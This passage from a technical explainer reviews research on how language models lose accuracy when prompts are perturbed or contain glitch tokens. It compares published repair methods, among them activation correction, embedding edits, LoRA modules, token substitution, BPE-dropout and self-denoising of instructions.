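Kostić and colleagues report that larger models lost more points on MMLU when synonyms replaced the original words. But weaker models have fewer points to lose. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%, and only accuracy above that level reflects knowledge. The last column of the table, calculated from the published scores, shows the share of this above-chance accuracy that each model lost.

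| Model | Original accuracy | Loss in points | Share of accuracy above 25% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B | 77.2% | 8.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |

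By this measure, the largest Qwen and Llama models did somewhat better than the smallest, and the largest and smallest Gemma models did about equally well. The results therefore don't show that size makes a model more fragile. On the other two tests, larger models tended to lose fewer points.

The figures also fit the idea that the synonyms ruined some questions. If a sixth of the questions had become unanswerable, every model would have lost about a sixth of its accuracy above 25%, and most of the models in the table lost roughly that much. The ranking of the 23 models on MMLU also hardly changed, as we would expect if the same damaged questions lowered every model's score.

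### Do new versions hold up better?

New model versions aren't always more durable than the ones they replace. Liu and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen models, and later extended the study to newer releases. In one test, the models labeled film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers altered the instruction in several ways, such as adding the random string "5yWbBXztUY" at the end. The last column shows the drop in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy.

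| GPT-3.5 version | Original instruction | Altered instruction | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 87.4% | 55.6% | 36% |
| November 2023 | 18.9% | 3.8% | 80% |
| January 2024 | 74.2% | 43.0% | 42% |

The November version did far worse than guessing, even with the original instruction. The researchers read its replies and found that it often ignored the required answer format. It had become worse at following instructions, so its low score doesn't necessarily mean it misunderstood the reviews.

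Performance fell less between later versions. On a test of whether a sentence answers a question, three successive versions of GPT-4o scored 88.9%, 88.1% and 83.0% with altered instructions. When Liu and colleagues also asked the models to choose between a true answer and a hallucinated one, the newest GPT-4o improved on questions and dialogue but was the worst of the three on summaries.

A user may not know that the model has changed. In February 2024, OpenAI switched the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June version to the January version. In weekly tests that Liu and colleagues were running at the time, scores fell on three of the five datasets and rose on another. Software that used this name would have started behaving differently even though its own code hadn't changed.

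Over longer periods, the gains are large. In IFEval++, the November 2023 release of GPT-3.5 passed all ten versions of a prompt for 27.9% of prompts, compared with 78.4% for GPT-5. That comparison exaggerates the progress somewhat, because the November release was unusually bad at following instructions. Recent progress depends on the measure. In Bogavelli and colleagues' tests, the overall score rose only from 90.2 for GPT-4.1 to 91.0 for GPT-5.2, but the loss from small text edits fell by half, from 5.2 points to 2.6.

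Anyone who depends on a model should repeat the test on each new version, using their own prompts. Otmakhova and colleagues also hope that developers will publish durability results in the model cards that describe new releases.

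## What makes a model more durable?

Developers can repair a model's faulty tokens, change how its tokenizer splits text, or correct unusual input before the model answers it. Repairs have the most direct evidence. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported in *GlitchPatch* that they fixed an average of 85.10% of faulty tokens across ten models by replacing them with ordinary tokens that spell the same text. Defences against unusual input in general have less evidence. In a 2025 experiment, asking a model to correct a damaged instruction before using it prevented about 42% of the loss in accuracy.

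### Training a model on its faulty tokens

Many faulty tokens are under-trained, so more training seems the obvious remedy. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tried this in *GlitchProber*, fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 3,000 examples of repeating a string and then measuring its other abilities.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 31.5% | 23.8% |
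| Programming, one attempt (HumanEval) | 12.9% | 0.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 45.3% | 22.9% |

On MMLU, the fine-tuned model did no better than guessing. The extra training had damaged skills that have nothing to do with repeating strings.

The damage isn't always so severe. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) fine-tuned the same model on its faulty tokens, and its MMLU score fell only from 46.4% to 42.3%. That is still a large loss for repairing tokens that most prompts don't contain, so researchers have looked for repairs that leave the rest of the model unchanged.

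### Three repairs inside the model

GlitchProber corrects a model's activations, which are the numbers that each layer computes while the model processes a text. Each position in these lists of numbers is called a neuron. Zhang, Bai and colleagues found that glitch tokens produce unusual activations, especially in the later layers, and they try to move these back towards the normal range:

1. They record the activations for a sample of normal tokens.
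2. They find the neurons whose activation is above 1 for more than 99% of the sample, and the neurons whose activation never exceeds 1.
3. When a known glitch token appears, they add an amount β to the neurons that should be active and divide the activations of the neurons that should be quiet by α.

A simple version fixes β at 1.5 and α at 4. It adds β to the value of a neuron that should be active, so 0.4 becomes 1.9, and divides the value of a neuron that should be quiet by α, so 3.2 becomes 0.8. This version repaired 36.79% of glitch tokens on average across five models. The full method, which calculates β and α from the differences between glitch and normal tokens, repaired 50.06%.

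The method probably can't do much better, because it moves a glitch token's activations towards what normal tokens have in common. That may remove some interference, but it doesn't give the model information about which letters a particular string contains.

As a side effect, GlitchProber lowered Llama 2's MMLU score from 45.3% to 41.7%. Fan and colleagues found a much larger loss in Yi-6B, whose score on school mathematics fell from 40.7% to 11.2%.

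GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, rewrites the embeddings of faulty tokens and needs no training. It mixes each faulty embedding with those of one to ten normal tokens nearby. A mixture of this kind has the form:

new embedding = (1 − a) × old embedding + a × average of the neighbours

The program tries values of a between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. It keeps the new embedding only if the model then passes behavioural tests, and otherwise restores the old one. The edit happens once, before anyone uses the model, so it doesn't slow down replies.

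An under-trained token's embedding may still point in a random direction, so its neighbours may have nothing to do with its text. Editing its embedding using a mixture of its neighbours' embeddings could then give the token a clear but wrong meaning. In models that use the same embedding table for input and output, the edit also changes how likely the model is to output the token.

GlitchCleaner adds a small module to some of the later layers. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to adjust a model by training only a few extra numbers. The original table of weights, W, stays fixed, and training changes two narrow tables, A and B. With the settings that Fan and colleagues chose, the layer then uses:

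W′ = W + λAB

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. A would have 1,000 rows and four columns, and B four rows and 1,000 columns, so together they would contain only 8,000. In the models tested, the module increased the number of parameters by less than 0.1%.

The module is on (λ = 1) if the prompt contains a known glitch token and off (λ = 0) if it doesn't, so the original model handles most prompts unchanged. When the module is on, though, it affects the whole prompt, including its ordinary words.

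The GlitchCleaner module repaired an average of 86.88% of glitch tokens across five models, from 69.38% in Gemma 2B to 94.80% in Mistral 7B. But Fan and colleagues trained the module on the same tokens they tested, apparently with the same wording. The result shows that a model with the module can repeat those strings on request, but it is weaker evidence that the model can use them in other tasks.

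### Why deleting merge rules fails

All three methods change what happens inside the model. Many companies prefer not to do that after testing and deploying a model, so Tang and colleagues looked for a fix that changes only the input.

They first tried to stop the tokenizer from producing glitch tokens. In two models, they deleted the final merge rule for every glitch token, so its text stays in smaller pieces, and then retested the whole vocabulary. The counts marked "about" in the table are the published percentages multiplied by the published totals.

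| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens before | 22,026 | 29,451 |
| Share of glitch tokens fixed | 36.82% (about 8,110) | 40.73% (about 12,000) |
| Share of normal tokens broken | 9.73% (about 10,340) | 6.48% (about 14,180) |
| Glitch tokens after | about 24,250 | about 31,640 |
| Glitch rate | 17.17% → 18.91% | 11.86% → 12.74% |

The share of glitch tokens that the deletions fixed was much larger than the share of normal tokens they broke. Both models still ended up with more faulty tokens, because normal tokens outnumber glitch tokens by about five to one in Llama and seven to one in Qwen.

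The normal tokens broke because BPE uses some glitch tokens as building blocks, as it uses "rastructure" to build "Infrastructure".

Splitting the glitch tokens into smaller pieces didn't solve the problem. When the researchers also deleted the rules for each token's two halves, the share of glitch tokens fixed fell to 33.14% in Llama but rose to 44.23% in Qwen. Deleting rules one level further down raised it to 37.84% in Llama and lowered it to 38.61% in Qwen. The number of broken normal tokens increased every time.

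### How GlitchPatch chooses a replacement

GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer unchanged. After the tokenizer splits a text, GlitchPatch replaces each known glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spells exactly the same thing. For example, it replaces "rastructure" only when that fragment is a token in the final split, so "Infrastructure" stays intact.

The program has to choose the replacement separately for each token. Suppose that a vocabulary contains the normal tokens "fort", "awesome", "for", "ta", "we" and "some" (an invented list). "Fortawesome", in lower case, could then become `fort / awesome` or `for / ta / we / some`. Before the model goes into service, the program makes its choice as follows:

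1. It finds sequences of normal tokens that spell the text and add at most eight tokens to the prompt.
2. It ranks them with a quick risk score and keeps the best eight.
3. It puts each of the eight into full prompts, and discards any that fails one of three basic tests.
4. It runs 12 more tests on the rest and picks the sequence with the highest utility.
5. It confirms the choice with four new tests. If the sequence fails any of them, the program keeps the original token.

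The risk score in step 2 is:

J = Σ f(token) + 0.5 × Σ f(neighbouring pair) + 0.02 × Δ

Here f is the share of three short tests that a token or pair fails, and Δ is the number of added tokens. Suppose "fort" and "awesome" each pass every test alone but fail one as a pair. Then J = 0 + 0.5 × 0.333 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.187. If "ta" fails one test alone and everything else passes, the four-token version has J = 0.333 + 0 + 0.02 × 3 = 0.393. Lower scores are better, so `fort / awesome` ranks first.

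The score includes pairs because tokens that work separately can fail together. When Tang and colleagues left pairs out of the score, the share of glitch tokens fixed in Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.50% to 81.73%. This is some of the clearest evidence that unusual combinations cause failures even when the tokens contain whole characters, although the comparison doesn't show which pairs were responsible.

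The utility in step 4 weighs the benefits of a replacement against its costs:

U = F ÷ 12 − 2 × R ÷ P − 0.02 × Δ ÷ 8

- F is the number of failed tests that the model now passes
- R is the number of passed tests that it now fails
- P is the number of tests that it passed with the original token

Suppose a model passes six of the 12 tests with the original token. A two-token replacement fixes five of the six failures and breaks nothing, so U = 5 ÷ 12 − 0 − 0.0025 = 0.414. If it also broke one of the six tests the model used to pass, U would fall by 0.333, to 0.081. With two broken tests, U would be −0.253. The program accepts only replacements with a utility above 0.05, so it would accept the replacement if it broke one test but reject it if it broke two.

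The formula doesn't work for a token that fails all 12 tests, because P would be zero. GlitchPatch doesn't change these tokens, even though they may need repair most. They made up only about 0.1% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B.

Most of the benefit comes from the wide search. The program fixed 87.50% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens with the full search, 73.82% when it could use only the pieces from which BPE had built each token, and 71.83% when it fully tested only the top-ranked candidate instead of the top eight.

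### How the four repairs compare

Tang and colleagues tested all four methods on the same ten models. They counted a token as fixed if the model could then repeat it, spell it and give its length.

| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Glitch rate afterwards | Preparation | Added reply time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | 14.88% | – | – |
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.63% | 11.37% | 2.19 hours | 9.2% |
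| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.39% | 6.30% | 4.28 hours | 0% |
| GlitchCleaner | Added module | 70.73% | 4.53% | 10.41 hours | 1.0% |
| GlitchPatch | Input tokens | 85.10% | 2.27% | 0.89 hours | under 0.1% |

The preparation times are for a computer with eight A100 graphics processors. GlitchPatch adds so little time partly because most requests contain no glitch token. When GlitchPatch replaced one, replies took 0.33–0.71% longer.

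GlitchPatch broke none of the normal tokens because it changes only prompts that contain a listed glitch token. A replacement could still disturb the words around it, so the researchers asked 1,500 questions about the other words in sentences that contained a repaired token. They found no sign of harm to those words, as six answers became correct and seven became wrong.

The fix rates somewhat favour GlitchPatch, because it chooses replacements using tests of repeating, spelling and counting, the same skills that the final test measures with different wording. Tang and colleagues therefore also compared the methods on three everyday tasks, using 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models. They didn't limit the sample to tokens that a method had repaired. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

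| Task | No repair | GlitchProber | GlitchEdit | GlitchCleaner | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question about a named thing | 43.7% | 45.2% | 51.4% | 58.4% | 69.3% |
| Copying a sentence exactly | 39.5% | 41.3% | 47.0% | 53.8% | 65.7% |
| Completing code with an unusual name | 52.6% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 61.3% | 68.3% |
| All three | 45.2% | 46.8% | 51.9% | 57.9% | 67.8% |

These results are more convincing than the fix rates. Answering a question about a named thing requires the model to recognize the name, so the gain of 25.6 points suggests that the models had often learned about it under other tokens. Repairing a token also reduced the models' prediction error on the next 32 tokens by 3.8% on average, even though those 32 tokens were the same with and without the repair.

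Even with GlitchPatch, the models failed almost a third of the tasks. Some of these failures may have causes other than faulty tokens, because a model can also not know an obscure name or miscopy a sentence. Running the same tasks with ordinary names of similar difficulty would show how many failures the tokens still cause.

### How far to trust the comparison

The same team developed GlitchEdit and GlitchPatch and ran the comparison, using its own versions of GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner. Those versions did much worse than the ones in the original papers. GlitchProber's fix rate was 24.63% instead of 50.06%, and GlitchCleaner's was 70.73% instead of 86.88%.

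Those original averages cover only the repetition task, but the extra tasks don't explain the gap. When Tang and colleagues counted only repetition failures, GlitchProber fixed 22.9% and GlitchCleaner 68.3%. Newer models don't explain all of the gap either. For GlitchCleaner on the same model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Fan and colleagues report a repair rate of 95.09%, and Tang and colleagues report 68.07%.

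Part of the difference probably comes from which tokens each study tested. Fan and colleagues left out special markers and tokens that ordinary text can't produce, while Tang and colleagues tested the entire vocabulary. The studies also used different prompts, and GlitchCleaner's original test apparently used the same prompts as its training.

Tang and colleagues may also have built GlitchCleaner differently from the original design, in which the added module does nothing unless the prompt contains a known glitch token. Normal tokens tested separately should therefore stay normal, but 713 of them became faulty in the comparison. GlitchPatch had the highest fix rate on all ten models, so this doesn't overturn the ranking, but an independent team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the size of the lead.

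GlitchPatch's rules also apply to only one version of one model, so a developer has to rebuild them after any further training or change to the vocabulary. Someone has to find the glitch tokens first. Users of a closed service can't install the rules themselves, because the service accepts text rather than tokens.

Some tokens have no usable replacement. In Qwen3.8-27B, 1,473 glitch tokens (5.00%) are single bytes or other short units that no sequence of normal tokens can spell. About 5.6% more had no candidate with high enough utility, and about 1.7% received a replacement that failed the final test.

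The rules also list only single tokens, so GlitchPatch does not replace two tokens that pass every test separately and fail only together, as those in an improbable bigram can. Few ordinary test questions contain a glitch token, so the repair barely changes a model's average score. It matters most for text with unusual names, such as program code and product databases.

### Varying the splits during training

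BPE-dropout, which Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita introduced in 2020, trains a model to handle several splits of the same text. The tokenizer randomly skips some merges during training, then applies all of them at inference.

The three invented merges for " cat" show the effect. The tokenizer first merges a and t, then adds c, and then adds the space. If it skips each merge with a probability of 10%, it produces these splits:

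| Split | Probability |
|---|---|
| `_cat` | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% |
| `_ / cat` | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1% |
| `_ / c / at` | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9.0% |
| `_ / c / a / t` | 10.0% |

The model still sees the normal token most of the time, but it also learns that the other sequences mean the same thing. This should help when a typing error or a stray space changes the split.

BPE-dropout could also prevent some glitch tokens. If the tokenizer sometimes skipped the last merge in " TheNitromeFan", for example, the model would see the shorter token " TheNitrome" more often. But skipping merges can't help with " SolidGoldMagikarp" if the string is missing from the training text.

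The main drawback is that training text takes more tokens. In the example, " cat" takes 1.56 tokens on average instead of one. The increase would differ for real text, depending on its words and on how often the tokenizer skips a merge. Developers also have to use the method during training, so it isn't a quick fix for a model already in use.

Tang and colleagues write that BPE-dropout and similar methods make models more robust to different splits, but they cite studies from 2018 to 2024 and didn't test the methods themselves. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows the need for such training more clearly than its benefit. For example, Ghosh and Jyothi measured large losses from random splits, but they didn't train a model with varied splits to see how much of the loss that would prevent.

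### Better tokenizers

A developer can avoid most incomplete tokens by stopping BPE from merging part of a character with anything outside it. In the earlier example with "né" and "nè", BPE first merged the letter n with C3, the byte that begins both accented letters. Under the new rule, it would have to complete the character by joining C3 to A9 or A8 before it could add the n.

Characters with three or four bytes need a stricter rule, because joining their first two bytes also creates an incomplete token. The tokenizer could add only whole characters to its vocabulary and keep the 256 single bytes for everything else. A rare character would then take up to four tokens, so text with many of them would become longer. Common text would hardly change, since incomplete tokens make up only about 1% of a typical vocabulary.

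The best evidence for splitting text between characters instead of through them is a 2025 experiment by Jang and colleagues. When they split strange phrases this way, four of the five models failed less often. A model trained with such splits from the start might do even better, but they didn't train one, and rare characters would still reach the model as separate bytes.

A developer can also prevent under-trained tokens by training the tokenizer and the model on the same text. Land and Bartolo found very few such tokens in GPT-NeoX, whose developers did this. A developer could find most of the remaining ones by counting how often each token occurs in the training data.

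The developer could then remove the rarest tokens before training begins. This should be much safer than the deletions Tang and colleagues tried, because the model wouldn't yet depend on the old splits. It would learn the word "Infrastructure" from whatever pieces the new tokenizer produced.

More training text may help too. Fan and colleagues found 2,539 glitch tokens in version 0.1 of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model and 1,020 in version 0.3. They believe broader training data left fewer tokens untrained. This is plausible, but two versions of a model differ in many ways, so the comparison can't confirm it.

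Developers can make these changes with little effort before training. After training, a new tokenizer would give the model unfamiliar tokens and splits, so it would need more training to use them well.

### Models that read bytes

Some models read bytes instead of tokens. Their vocabulary needs only the 256 byte values and a few markers, and nearly all the bytes that valid text uses are common. Such a model would read a rare username as a series of familiar bytes, so the username couldn't become a glitch token in the usual sense. The model would also avoid improbable bigrams made of two large, incomplete tokens.

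Reading bytes instead of tokens makes the input much longer. The word " cat", with its leading space, is one token but four bytes. A model's attention normally compares each position with all the earlier ones, so an input four times as long needs about 16 times as many comparisons. Some designs reduce this number by grouping bytes inside the model.

A model trained on tokens can't simply switch to bytes. Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with single characters or bytes in three models, with no limit on length. This fixed 47.58–53.89% of the tokens, compared with 85–89% for GlitchPatch. The models had been trained mainly on larger pieces of text, so single bytes were often unfamiliar too.

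That result is weak evidence about models trained on bytes from the start. All ten models in *GlitchPatch* use BPE, so the case for byte models rests on their design rather than on a direct comparison. That design also doesn't prevent failures unrelated to tokenization. A model that processes a row of dashes correctly, byte by byte, can still mistake it for the start of a document.

### Cleaning the input

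A developer can also clean a message before the model receives it. Simple software can remove invisible characters, reduce repeated spaces to one, or delete stray punctuation at the end. This takes almost no computation and should prevent some accidental failures.

Changing an odd string can cause problems because it may be exactly what the user needs. Three dashes can be a mistake at the end of a question, but many settings files require them. Repeated spaces can matter in program code. Adding a space to "fortawesome" would avoid the glitch token but change the name, and a program that searched for the new name might find nothing. For this reason, Tang and colleagues rule out inserting spaces or deleting characters in GlitchPatch.

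Software can instead block text that looks unpredictable or refuse to answer when the model's first token has high entropy, but these filters risk rejecting unusual requests that make sense.

A more ambitious way to clean up an instruction is to guess what the user meant. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, perplexity smoothing, in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The program finds the words that affect an instruction's perplexity most, hides them one at a time, and uses another language model to suggest replacements. It then keeps the versions with the lowest perplexity.

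Damaged instructions lowered accuracy by an average of about 12.6%, and smoothing them increased the loss to about 14.6%. The smoothing program may have replaced a slightly damaged word with a common word that meant something else, since the most predictable wording isn't necessarily the intended one.

### Letting the model correct its instructions

Self-denoising worked better in the same study from Imperial College London. The model receives a damaged instruction, a request to restore it, and a few examples of damaged and restored text. It then uses its corrected version for the actual task.

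Agrawal and colleagues tested two models, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Flan-T5 Large. The tasks were judging whether a sentence is grammatical, judging whether a film review is positive, and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. For each task, they wrote out six instructions from an existing collection and damaged them in two ways:

- character changes, which add, delete or replace letters
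- word changes, which replace words with others of similar meaning

A program searched for the changes that lowered accuracy most, but it couldn't alter the answer labels or small words such as "the". The figures therefore measure close to the worst damage the search could find, rather than the effect of typical user errors.

The researchers measured the loss as a share of the original accuracy:

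loss = 1 − (number right with the damaged instruction ÷ number right with the original)

If a model got 900 answers right with the original instruction and 720 with the damaged one, the loss would be 1 − 720 ÷ 900 = 20%. The table shows the average loss for each method.

| Method | Loss from character changes | Loss from word changes | Reduction in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.7% | 17.4% | – |
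| Perplexity smoothing | 11.0% | 18.2% | −16.3% |
| Majority vote | 3.7% | 13.0% | 33.3% |
| Representation alignment | 5.3% | 11.3% | 33.8% |
| Self-denoising, one pass | 1.6% | 13.0% | 41.7% |
| Self-denoising, up to five passes | 1.5% | 12.5% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuned self-denoising, up to five passes | 3.0% | 7.2% | 59.2% |

For the majority vote, the model wrote several corrected versions of the instruction, answered each one, and chose the most common answer. Representation alignment trained the model to produce similar internal representations for the damaged and original instructions.

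The percentages in the last column are relative. A single pass of self-denoising lowered the average loss from about 12.6% to 7.3%, so it prevented 41.7% of the loss. It prevented about 79% of the loss from misspellings but only 25% of the loss from changed words. A misspelled word usually still resembles the original, while a wrong but correctly spelled word shows fewer signs of being an error. Some of the word changes may also have altered the task itself.

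Repeating the correction hardly helped. Compared with plain self-denoising, fine-tuning helped much more with changed words but slightly less with misspellings. The researchers trained the fine-tuned version on 2,900 pairs of damaged and original texts. Some of these came from PromptBench, which also supplied the test instructions, so the fine-tuned version may have had an advantage.

Self-denoising needs at least one extra call to the model and up to five in the repeated version. If a company uses the same instruction on thousands of documents, the model has to correct it only once, so the extra calls add little work. A chatbot would have to check every new message, which would make replies slower and more expensive. Agrawal and colleagues report that the method made little difference to accuracy when the instruction was already clean.

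The experiment covered only simple classification with two small, older models. It doesn't show whether current models would gain as much or whether self-denoising would help with long documents and exact requirements. For example, a model might "correct" an unusual name in a user's message. The standard instructions in this test didn't carry that risk.

The method is also a poor fit for glitch tokens, because the model has to read the faulty token to correct it. An early version of ChatGPT that read " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" might have written "distribute" into the corrected instruction. Later steps would have received an ordinary word, with no sign of the error. GlitchPatch avoids this problem by changing the tokens before the model reads them.

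A message made up only of stray symbols, such as a row of dashes, contains no damaged instruction to restore, and a model asked to complete it might invent one. A system prompt that describes a chat with a user addresses that failure more directly.
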